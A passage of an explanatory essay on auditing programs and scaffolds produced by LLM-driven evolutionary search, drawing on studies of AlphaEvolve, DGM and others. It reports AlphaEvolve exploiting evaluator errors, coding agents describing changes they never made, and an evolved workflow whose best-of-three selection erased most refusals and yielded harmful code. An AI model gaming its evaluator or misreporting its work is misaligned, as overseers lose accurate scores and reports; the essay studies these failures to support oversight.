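| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
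| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library |

A language model then labelled every edit in the dataset. To check its labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two gave exactly the same set of labels to 74.5% of these edits. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. This is good agreement, but the 200 edits came from only three runs, and the one human annotator had also drafted the categories.

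Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. The odds that an edit improved the score were 1.55 times as high if it was an architectural change, as about a tenth of edits were, and 1.61 times as high if it improved efficiency. The figure was 3.58 for edits to external dependencies, but it is based on 104 edits, and Pelleriti and colleagues report that this was the only type the labelling model handled poorly.

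The labels don't establish what caused an improvement, partly because 67.4% of the edits have at least two of them. A label can also leave a gain unexplained. In a contest run, the edit that Pelleriti and colleagues present as their cleanest refactor moved a type definition nearer the top of the file without changing the algorithm, and the score rose by 9,248 points. C++ requires a definition to come before the code that relies on it, so the parent probably failed to compile and scored nothing. A reader who saw only the diff, and not the parent's error log, wouldn't know why the score rose so much.

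#### Constants

To separate the effect of a method from the effect of its constants, Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as $p = s(\theta)$, where $s$ is its structure and $\theta$ the list of numbers in it. They then compare the final best score of the whole search, $f_{\text{evo}}$, with the best score that the structure of a single program can reach through tuning alone:

$$\Delta(s) = f_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s(\theta))$$

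A large positive gap means that the search found something that tuning this structure could not have provided.

They took 36 programs from the middle of various runs. For each one, a language model chose up to eight constants and a plausible range for each. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try, then searched for better values in 24 evaluations. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, made no difference to 8 and made 6 worse.

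For 15 of the programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned version with the final winner of the same run. The tuned version matched or beat the winner in 13 cases. The biggest gain was on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks where to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The search reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from partway through the same run gave 0.886.

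This shows that on these problems, a short round of tuning could usually have replaced the later iterations. It doesn't show that the search was useless, because the mid-run programs already contained the structure the search had found by then. The gap may overstate the value of new structure, because 24 evaluations are unlikely to find the best constants. But 15 programs is a small sample, and Pelleriti and colleagues report this comparison only for mathematical tasks.

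A reader of one of those final programs would see a complete algorithm and probably credit the last gains to its design, but an earlier version with better numerical values would have performed as well.

#### Visible and private tests

AtCoder's problems come with public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the contest. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private tests. They describe a framework as overfitting when its public score rose while its private result fell. They report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their table shows three: EvoX on 3 of 8 problems, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7.

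Six of the nine cases were mild, losing fewer than 70 rating points, and two of these lost 3 points or fewer, which could easily be noise. The other three lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995. The loss of 1,610 came from ShinkaEvolve on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Both programs had improved on the public tests, so nobody could have told from the public score which one would fail.

#### Repeated lines and short lineages

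Searches also spend much of their effort restoring lines they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added by an edit had appeared earlier in the same lineage and then been deleted, typically five iterations before. This share rose during the run in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the search changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored 0.99992, then removed and restored it again.

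The main text calls these lines byte-identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that return with different numbers and lines where only comments or spacing changed. The share of exact repeats must therefore be below 30%. A line shown as added in a diff against the parent may have existed in the grandparent, so only someone with the whole lineage can check whether it is new.

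Reading the whole lineage is less work than it sounds. A typical run made about 100 programs, but the median lineage from the starting program to the final best one was 4 steps in the contest problems and 6 in the mathematical ones. The programs didn't grow much either. In the mathematical runs, the median best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In the contest runs, which started from much longer programs, neither the length nor the number of constants changed noticeably.

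### Turning a stored program into an experiment

Because the archive keeps working programs, an engineer who can't find the reason for a score by reading a program can run experiments on it. The most direct is ablation, which means removing one component and running the program again. If the score stays the same, the component wasn't responsible. If the score falls, the component contributed, at least in combination with the rest. An engineer could test node 114 this way by restoring the deleted markers and checking whether it still got full marks.

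AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication code came from 15 successive mutations. An engineer could run an ablation by undoing each mutation in turn, which takes only 15 extra versions, as long as the code still runs without it. But if two mutations do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference, and the engineer might conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of mutations would settle the question, but there are 32,768 of them.

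Noise increases the number of runs an ablation needs. If the evaluator gives the same score every time and covers everything of interest, one run per version is enough. But if an agent solves around 40% of its tasks, an engineer needs about 770 tasks per version to detect a 5-point difference at two standard errors, using an independent sample for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number if they tend to succeed on the same ones. Otherwise, the result of a small ablation could be due to chance, just as the original score could.

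Replay shows whether the search would find something equally good if it ran again. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes a model call in a search as a draw from a probability distribution $q(x' \mid r)$, where $r$ is the information in the prompt and $x'$ is the resulting candidate. A winning program is one such draw, so an engineer who has kept the prompt can draw again and see what else was likely.

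Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and sent the saved prompt from each to a model ten times. The resulting programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. The median replay reached 0.76 of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that replaying the prompt broadly reproduces the gain but not the specific program.

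That conclusion seems too strong. The 0.76 is measured against the original program's whole score, but the improvement over its parent matters more. Suppose a parent scores 95 and its child scores 100. A replay that scores 95 has recovered 95% of the child's score and none of its improvement. Something like this may have happened in one of the paper's examples, an autocorrelation problem with a ratio of 0.96, which Pelleriti and colleagues label "parent-revert". Without the parents' scores, it's hard to tell how much of the 0.76 came from the prompt and how much from the program already in it.

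Still, the experiment was possible, which is an advantage of keeping code. An engineer can remove one function, change one constant or go back one step in the lineage, and attribute the change in score to that edit. Researchers also run ablations on neural networks by switching off groups of units, but the groups don't have names or obvious roles, and a single behaviour may be spread over many of them.

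The advantage also depends on records other than the source code. EvoTrace keeps the prompts and the evaluator's command, time limits and software dependencies. A Git history without these records would let a reviewer read the code but replay little of it. Pelleriti and colleagues left out any run that they couldn't execute again. EvoReplay also supports ablation, although the paper's main experiments use tuning and replay.

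Each kind of experiment can rule out only some of the reasons a candidate passed. A new set of tests exposes both chance and overfitting, but a lower score doesn't show which of them caused the earlier pass. If the candidate's runs vary, an engineer can also run it several times on the old tests, where a lucky run won't repeat but an overfitted program will keep doing well. This fails if the luck lay in which tasks the evaluator happened to use, because those tasks are the same in every run. None of these experiments will expose objective hacking if every run uses the same faulty evaluator.

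### The reasons that models write down

Many searches store an explanation beside each change, such as a proposal, a code comment or a commit message (the note that goes with a saved version). It's quicker to read than a diff and seems to show why the candidate passed, but the model usually writes it before the evaluator has run, so a claim that the change will help is a prediction. And since the evaluator scores only the code, the search doesn't reward accurate explanations.

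Two 2026 studies checked whether such explanations at least describe the change correctly. Both looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, submitted with a description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues, in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the file types it mentioned matched those in the diff, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

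By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched the code badly. The rate varied from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true figure is probably higher, because the measure detected only 55% of the bad descriptions in a set of 600 that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type of error. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes it had made. For refactoring, omission was the most common error, at 40.5%. Such omissions matter in agent search because an edit that looks like tidying can have a large effect on the score.

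Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with badly matching descriptions, against 80.0% of the others. The study can't show whether they noticed the mismatch, though it would be encouraging if they had. Some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to first check that the diff isn't empty.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared how well agents and people describe their code changes. For single commits, they had a separate model write a message from each diff and measured how similar in meaning that message was to the real one. Agents scored 0.72 and people scored 0.68. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the messages of the commits inside it, and agents scored slightly lower than people, at 0.86 against 0.88.

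The differences are small, and similarity of meaning is only a rough measure of accuracy. If the pattern carries over to agent search, explanations of single mutations will be more reliable than summaries of how the winning candidate was produced. Pham and Ghaleb also cite an earlier finding that about 20% of generated commit messages contained hallucinated content.

Neither study tested whether the stated reason for an improvement was the real one. An agent could list every changed line accurately, credit the wrong line for the improvement, and still score well on both measures. The accurate comment in node 114 would probably score well too.

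Explanations can also sound more ambitious than the code, so a reader who relies on them can overestimate how inventive the search was. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Claude Code had ten iterations to choose training examples for a model that handles images and text. The paper reports that optional guidance led the agent to name richer strategies, but it still mostly tried low-effort variants of earlier attempts, such as new quotas and length filters.

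A stored explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If a model writes that a new scoring term caused the improvement, an engineer knows which term to remove first.

### What mathematicians learned from AlphaEvolve

Mathematics is the field where people have tried hardest to learn from what a search produces. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. The team included Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians.

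Georgiev and colleagues used the system in two ways. In search mode, each candidate is a program that searches for a good object within a time limit and is scored on the best one it finds. The programs build on one another's results, so the final object may come from a chain of specialised programs. Georgiev and colleagues write that people can study the object but can't easily interpret the programs that found it. In generalizer mode, each candidate has to construct an object for any size of the problem, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but when it works, the code is a general method that a mathematician can try to prove correct.

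Some of the recipes taught the team something. A Kakeya set over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points, for every prime $p$ that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This slightly refined the best known bound. For constructions like this one, Google DeepMind's Deep Think, a reasoning system, proposed proofs, and in one instance another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a form that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, which explained the size of the error term. That proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by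 hand.

In the related Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added some ideas from probability, and arrived at a better construction, which Tao is publishing separately. AlphaEvolve's code was neither optimal nor easy to understand, but it was useful because experts could see an idea in it worth developing.

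The Kakeya needle problem shows both a drawback and a benefit of asking for readable programs. The task is to slide thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve needed only 5 to 10 steps to find irregular arrangements that beat a published construction by the mathematician Uri Keich. When the team asked for concise, human-readable algorithms that worked for any number of triangles, the results were worse than Keich's until the team suggested his construction as a starting point.

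The new programs then did noticeably worse just after each power of two. The team looked at the arrangements and saw that the program was placing the extra triangle far from the others. They told AlphaEvolve to avoid this, and the results improved. In this case people understood why a candidate scored as it did and acted on it.

Georgiev and colleagues learned less from other successes. For one problem about autocorrelation (how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself), AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound from 0.9016, which two other researchers had recently reached, to 0.961. The function it found has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that Georgiev's team found it difficult to plot. The bound is still valid, because proving that a quantity can reach 0.961 only requires exhibiting one function that does so and calculating correctly.

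When an agent scaffold solves 57% of 50 tasks, the score measures its performance on those tasks, but its developers care about the tasks they haven't tried yet. Whether the score carries over to them depends on why the scaffold did well. The number of failed attempts also affects how much anyone should expect from a system next time, although it can't make a correct construction wrong. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, complained that the original announcement described 13 problems on which the system beat the best known result but left out the more than 37 on which it didn't, along with the number of attempts and the human effort involved. Georgiev and colleagues later reported every problem they tried, including the failures.

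They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in how they had set up a problem. Some evaluators checked that a function was positive at only a limited number of points, so a candidate could pass while being negative elsewhere. The clearest case was the first problem the team attempted, where AlphaEvolve could propose any function and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. The search always eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates to get an impossibly high score.

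The formula for such a function can be easy to read, but the flaw is in how the function interacts with the evaluator's sample points, which are in the evaluator's code. In this problem, nobody needed to read either the formula or the code, because other mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411.

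## Whether selection makes code harder to read

Reading a candidate and experimenting on it are practical only if the code stays readable as the search goes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warned that repeated self-modification might make an agent's logic steadily harder to follow. Genetic programming, the older method behind agent search, gives some grounds for the worry, because its programs often keep growing without a matching gain in function, which researchers call bloat.

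### Why evolved programs grow

In classic genetic programming, a program is a tree of operations. The search makes a child by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another, regardless of what the code does.

Suppose a program has 20 operations and all of them matter. Every cut hits working code, so most of the program's children will be worse than their parent. A second program has the same 20 operations plus 60 that have no effect, such as a branch multiplied by zero. It scores the same, but three quarters of the cuts land in the useless code and leave the child working as before. More of its children survive, and they inherit the useless code. After many generations, most of the population carries such code, although it never raised any program's score.

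Another explanation is that selection removes very short programs. Crossover produces many of these, and they are usually too small to work. Crossover alone doesn't change the average length, because whatever one child loses the other gains, but once selection removes the very short programs, those that remain are longer on average.

Whatever the cause, the rate of growth follows a simple formula. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, connect it to a theorem that George Price published in 1970 about how selection changes the average of any inherited trait. Let $\ell$ be a program's length and $f$ its fitness, and suppose that programs become parents in proportion to their fitness. The expected change in mean length from one generation to the next is then

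$$E[\Delta\bar{\ell}\,] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar{f}}$$

where the covariance is positive if longer programs tend to be fitter, and the bars denote averages.

If three programs have lengths 10, 20 and 30 and fitness 2, 1 and 3, their mean length is 20 and their mean fitness is 2. The mean of length times fitness is $(20 + 20 + 90)/3 = 43.33$, so the covariance is $43.33 - 20 \times 2 = 3.33$. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives 1.67, so the expected mean length rises from 20 to 21.67 in one generation.

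The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty of $c$ for each unit of length. This reduces the covariance to $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, which is zero when

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = \frac{3.33}{66.67} = 0.05$$

| Length | Fitness | Share of offspring | Fitness after penalty | Share of offspring after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 50% |
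| 20 | 1 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 50% |

With the penalty, the expected mean length stays at 20. The right value of $c$ changes as the population changes, so Poli and McPhee reset it during the run. In their experiments, this tightly controlled average program size.

However, an overseer reads the winning program rather than the average one, and the penalty does less to limit the winner's length. In the example, the longest program still produces half of the offspring, and the mean length stays at 20 only because the shortest program now produces the other half. The penalty also makes a program that scores 3 and one that scores 2 equally likely to be parents, so the search spends more of its effort on weaker programs.

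The formula also omits a term in Price's theorem, the average change in length between a parent and its child. This term is zero for crossover but may not be for a language model. If a model adds two lines every time it rewrites a program, the expected mean in the example rises to 23.67 without the penalty and to 22 with it. So code can grow because selection favours long programs or because rewrites tend to add code, and a length penalty tuned to offset selection won't stop the growth from rewrites.

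### Thompson's circuit

Even a small selected design can baffle its maker. In the classic case, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He let the search use 100 of the chip's cells and gave it no clock, the regular pulse that keeps an ordinary digital circuit in step. The search found a working circuit after several thousand generations.

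Thompson had a short, complete list of the circuit's cells and connections, but he couldn't say how the circuit worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip, so it evidently relied on physical properties of the silicon that a wiring diagram leaves out. Later analysis explained much of its behaviour, but took far longer than reading the diagram.

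The circuit is an extreme example, since most software doesn't depend on the physics of one chip. But selection tested only whether the output was right. Human engineers use clocks and standard components partly so that other engineers can follow their designs, and Thompson's evaluator didn't reward that.

### When a language model writes the changes

Using a language model to edit programs should reduce bloat for two reasons. The model reads the parent program and chooses what to change, so useless code protects useful code less than it does when programs are cut at random. The model was also trained on code that people wrote for other people, and it tends to produce named functions, comments and familiar algorithms even when nobody asks for them.

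The measurements are mixed. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) studied searches in which models design optimisation algorithms. One of the frameworks, LLaMEA, keeps one program at a time, asks the model for a single variant, and switches to the variant if it does better. The researchers measured program size in lexical tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code) and report that it trended consistently upward in LLaMEA runs, most strongly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They show the trend in plots of individual runs but don't give a growth factor, so it's hard to say how much harder the later programs would be to read.

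They also found that more complicated programs scored better on black-box optimisation (finding the minimum of a function without knowing its formula) and on packing items into bins. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler programs scored better, but the code there also grew as the search went on. If that pattern holds up, selection would have favoured simpler programs on that problem and can't explain the growth, so the model must have been adding code that wasn't needed to score well. This is only an inference, because the correlations vary from one model to another and used measures of complexity other than total size.

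Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest numbers in *LLM-Meta-SR*. They used a language model to search for better selection rules, written in Python, for symbolic regression, a method that evolves formulas to fit data. A selection rule picks which formulas become parents. Each search ran for 20 generations of 20 candidate rules, and 19 of every 20 new candidates were made by asking the model to combine two earlier ones.

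To control length, the team asked in the prompt for programs of at most 30 lines, and their survival rule penalized a candidate if another was at least as good and no longer. The penalty was larger the more similar the two were. They ran the search with and without these controls, and with and without advice in the prompt about what a good selection rule should do. The table gives the median of three runs for the best program found. The score measures fit on four datasets, and 1 is perfect.

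| Model | Advice in the prompt | With length control | Without length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 lines, score 0.84 | 80 lines, score 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 lines, score 0.75 | 222 lines, score 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 lines, score 0.85 | 124 lines, score 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 lines, score 0.81 | 211 lines, score 0.80 |

Without length control, the programs were between about two and six times as long and no better. This fits the textbook definition of bloat, and it happened with a language model writing every line. The 222-line figure comes from a single run, the only one of three that finished within 24 hours, and the lengths with GPT-5 Mini varied widely. Removing the length control also meant switching to a different survival rule, so length pressure may not account for the whole difference. Still, the programs were longer without length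 control in all four comparisons.

Without length control, including the advice in the prompt also made the programs much shorter. The advice included keeping the population diverse and favouring compact formulas, but not writing compact Python. A plausible reason for the difference in length is that, without guidance on what should work, the model keeps adding code that might help.

Programs grew much less in the 121 searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. The median best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program on mathematical tasks and about the same length on programming contests. Part of the difference may be the number of steps. The median lineage on the mathematical tasks had only 6, so growth of a third means about 5% per step. At that rate, a program would be 2.6 times as long after 20 steps, which is comparable to the growth in *LLM-Meta-SR*. The starting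 point also matters. The contest searches started from long programs that already worked, and a model asked to improve one of those may change a few lines, whereas a model asked to merge two programs can easily keep most of both.

The code stays readable mainly because of the model's habits, which vary and which the evaluator doesn't enforce. Two candidates with the same logic get the same score even if one has clear names and accurate comments and the other has misleading names and no comments, so selection doesn't favor the readable one. It is hard to predict from these studies what a newer model would do, since most of the models in them date from 2025 or earlier.

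### Length, tangled structure and unfamiliar ideas

A program can be hard to read because it is long, because its parts are tangled together, or because it relies on an idea the reader doesn't know. Bloat is mostly a problem of length. Thompson's circuit was short but hard to follow because it worked in an unfamiliar way.

Van Stein and colleagues measure code structure in ways that include nesting depth and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. An `if` with one alternative has two paths. Such measures can flag a function with thirty branches, but the researchers mostly relied on token counts, which measure length, because the way each search framework is organised strongly affects the number of paths. They also acknowledge that a badly configured algorithm has the same structural features as a well-tuned one. Giving every variable a misleading name wouldn't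 change these features either, although it would make the code much harder to read.

A formula from *LLM-Meta-SR* shows what these measures can miss. The model had combined two parents that each penalised large formulas, and it gave the child this penalty:

$$(s+h)\times\frac{0.4+0.6\,t}{40+60\,t}$$

Here $s$ and $h$ are the size and height of the formula being judged, and $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the search to 1 at the end. The top of the fraction is always one hundredth of the bottom, so the penalty is $(s+h)/100$ throughout the search. But because $t$ appears twice in the expression, a reader would probably conclude that the penalty changes over time, as it did in both parents.

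Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of the model blending the parents' code, and the constant value does lie between the two parents' values. But the value no longer depends on time, although the remaining code looks as if it does. This code is as useless as a branch multiplied by zero, but it looks deliberate. It occupies one line and has no branches, so neither a line count nor a path count would detect it. Someone checking the code could find it by evaluating the fraction at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, or by simplifying it with an algebra program.

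No comparable measure exists for how unfamiliar the ideas in a piece of code are, because that depends on the reader. AlphaEvolve's seven-line scheduling rule can be easy for one engineer to understand and hard for another. To measure this, researchers would have to show people selected code and ask them what it does. None of the studies described here did that with independent readers, so their evidence on readability covers only size and structure.

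### What the remedies cost

#### Shorter code

In the *LLM-Meta-SR* experiments, programs with controlled length scored as well as uncontrolled ones, but that won't be true everywhere. On the two benchmarks where van Stein and colleagues found that complicated programs did better, a strong penalty could remove the code that produced the gain. A strict limit can also eliminate a long program before a later generation can use a valuable part of it, as genetic programmers have long known.

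They also developed milder rules. One selects the shorter program only when two scores are exactly equal. This does not lower scores, but it seldom applies when scores have many decimal places. Another, the double tournament, first picks several winners by fitness and then chooses among them by size.

Models don't always respect a limit stated in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues added the survival rule. Even with both controls, the programs in their table exceed 30 lines.

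Readability also depends on what the penalty counts. The team counted lines, excluding blank lines and comments, because a line count depends less on the length of variable names. A penalty on characters would favour a variable called `q` over one called `queue_length`. But a penalty on lines favours putting several operations on one line, which could also make a program shorter and harder to read.

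#### Pruning

An engineer can shorten the winning program after the search instead of limiting growth during it. A simple pruning pass removes each part of the program in turn, scores the program again, and restores the part only if the score has dropped.

Testing lines by removing them mostly takes computing time. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, an evaluation takes hundreds of seconds on average. At 300 seconds each, testing an 80-line program one line at a time would take nearly seven hours. If the evaluator is noisy, the noise may also hide a small loss from each removal, and these losses add up.

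A more serious problem with pruning by score is that it deletes whatever the evaluator doesn't test. The cache simulator in *VULCAN* could remove an object in two ways, and the evaluation used only one. A pruning pass guided by that evaluation would have deleted the code for the other, along with any check for rare errors, leaving code that was easier to read but broken. A reviewer therefore has to read the deletions as carefully as the additions.

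#### Descriptions written with the code

Another approach leaves the code alone and has the model explain it. *SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to evolve rules for traffic lights in a simulated network of 16 junctions. Each rule scores every possible set of green lights based on the number and spacing of the waiting vehicles, and the set with the highest score turns green. The model had to describe each rule's strategy and give some guidance on how the rule makes decisions, but the evaluator ran only the code.

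Requiring the model to describe its strategy in text did not visibly reduce fitness. Over 100 generations on one traffic scenario, fitness improved by 47.3% with descriptions and by 39.9% without. Lei and colleagues suggest that descriptions helped because stating a strategy first makes the model plan its changes. But each figure appears to come from a single run of a random process, so the difference could be luck.

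The researchers then compared 50 descriptions with the code. They judged 43 accurate, found that the other seven left out minor details, and found no contradictions. This was an informal check of their own system, and with only 50 samples, the true contradiction rate could still be up to about 6%.

An accurate description can still omit what a reader needs. The best rule from that scenario has this core:

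```
if waiting > 5:
    value[0] += waiting * (max(1, dist))
elif waiting > 0:
    value[0] += waiting * 2
```

According to its description, heavy queues get a score adjusted for distance, while light queues get a linear boost. Both statements are correct. But if the average distance between vehicles, `dist`, is 1 or less, a queue of six scores 6 and a queue of five scores 10, so the longer queue gets lower priority. Whether this ever happens depends on how the simulator measures distance. A reader who tries a few numbers in the code can notice this possibility, which the description doesn't mention.

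The code in *SignalClaw* stayed small. The starting rule had 3 syntax-tree nodes (the parts Python divides a program into), the best rule had 15 to 20, and rules from the end of the search had 12 to 18. This is weak evidence about bloat in general, because the system allowed only a short list of variables and operations.

The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping the rules readable. On six scenarios with ordinary traffic, the evolved rules had an average delay of about 8.7 seconds, against 8.5 for a neural network with more than 16,000 parameters. PI-Light, an earlier system that searches for one-line formulas of 3 to 7 nodes, also averaged 8.7. Both were therefore about 2% worse than the network, and the evolved rules had no advantage over PI-Light's shorter formulas. The differences on individual scenarios were larger and went in both directions.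 The neural network was also basic, and a stronger one might have widened the gap.

#### Explanations written afterwards

A team can also evolve code with ordinary genetic programming and ask a language model to explain the result. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) did this with rules for assigning jobs to machines in a simulated factory. ChatGPT read earlier rules to suggest a starting population, and in the full design it also translates the final rule into plain English. The translation happens after the search, so it can't lower the rule's score, but no later step tests whether it is accurate.

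Xu and colleagues planned to judge the explanations for clarity and fidelity to the rules, but they report no measurement of either. In their printed example, ChatGPT's analysis of several evolved rules includes the claim that one "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". Slack is the spare time before a job is due, and the system has a variable for it. The rule contains transport time but neither slack nor the due date.

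Another rule in the example is long and deeply nested. ChatGPT summarizes it as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work. One part of the rule subtracts the number of operations in a queue from itself, multiplies the resulting zero by another term, and adds the product to the total. This is bloat in the original sense, and it appeared even though the run limited every tree to a depth of 8 to prevent it. The summary doesn't mention this, so someone who read only the summary would think the rule was tidier than it is.

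The method may even have added to the length. Xu and colleagues found that the best starting rules from ChatGPT used more variables than the best random ones, and they suggest this is because ChatGPT's rules are often longer and more complex.

Some of these errors would be easy to catch automatically. Searching the first rule for the variables mentioned in its explanation would have shown that slack wasn't in it, and a standard algebra program would have removed the zero from the second rule before ChatGPT tried to explain it.

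## When the text is clear but the behaviour is set by the model that runs it

Each factory rule was a formula with a definite meaning, so a simple check could expose the errors in ChatGPT's explanations. The effect of a prompt, however, depends on the model that receives it, so a reader can see what someone asked for without knowing what the model will do.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output of an agent with a memory as

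$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the task, $M(x)$ is the set of stored entries that the agent retrieves for it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. A reviewer can read every entry in the memory. To predict $y$, she would also have to know which tasks will come up, which entries the agent will retrieve for each, and how the model will respond to the combination.

### How much the text settles

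The artifacts that a search keeps differ in how far their text fixes behaviour:

| Artifact | What the text settles | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Every step, given the same inputs and software | Nothing |
| Scaffold code | Which tools exist, when the model runs, when to stop | What it writes and how it uses the tools |
| Skill | A recommended procedure | Whether to load it and whether to follow it |
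| Prompt | A request that accompanies every task | How to interpret the request and weigh it against the task |
| Memory | A record of earlier work, or a lesson from it | Whether it applies to the new task, and what to do about it |

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is in the first row because its formula fixes every score. Scaffold code fixes only part of an agent's behaviour. A loop that allows ten attempts limits the agent to ten, whatever the model writes, but the code doesn't determine what the model does within each attempt.

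*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents use tools they wrote themselves. Each agent faced 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task, it could write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second, careless use of the tool was dangerous, for instance because the archive might contain a file path leading outside the folder. Depending on the model, agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool itself was vulnerable, and a reviewer could have found the flaw in its code. But in 20% to 40% of all cases, the tool was sound and the agent applied it without the necessary checks, so a reviewer who read only the tool would have had no reason to reject it.

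### One scaffold, three models

Zhang and colleagues directly tested how much the model matters. The DGM had evolved its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers ran the starting scaffold and the evolved one with each of two other models, testing each combination on 200 tasks.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
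| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models, and all three models did gain. The scaffold also raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark the search hadn't used, from 14.2% to 28.9%. A scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The size of the gains matters more to someone reading the scaffold. The same files raised one model's score by 10 points and another's by 40.5, and nothing in the code shows which model will gain more. The three models scored within 4 points of one another with the starting scaffold, a difference that could easily be chance, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were 26.5 points apart with the evolved one.

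Each score in the archive therefore measures the scaffold together with the model that ran it. If an operator later switches to a newer model, the scaffold's diff will be empty, but the agent may behave quite differently.

A change to a scaffold can also affect behaviour that nobody was measuring. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, which searches for better workflows, on coding problems with the model Qwen2.5-72B. The search started from a workflow that asked the model for one answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow asked for three independent answers and had the model choose one, much like the DGM's change to make several attempts and keep the best.

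They then gave both workflows requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the starting workflow to 5.6% with the evolved one, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In one example they examined, the selection step had selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated the communication by printing messages.

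Selecting from several attempts may be another part of the explanation. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts will all end in refusal about 4.8% of the time ($0.363^3$), which is close to the measured 5.6%. A selection step that picks any answer over a refusal would therefore remove most refusals. This estimate is rough, because a model that refuses a request once is probably more likely to refuse it again. The workflow's code is short and has nothing to do with safety. To predict its effect, a reviewer would also have needed to know how the model's refusals vary from one attempt to the next.

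### Skills that agents don't load or don't follow

A skill affects an agent only if the agent loads it and then follows it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often both happen. A harness is the set of prompts, skills, memories and tools around a model. Agents worked through three benchmarks while a second model revised the harness, and the researchers varied separately which model wrote the revisions and which model used them.

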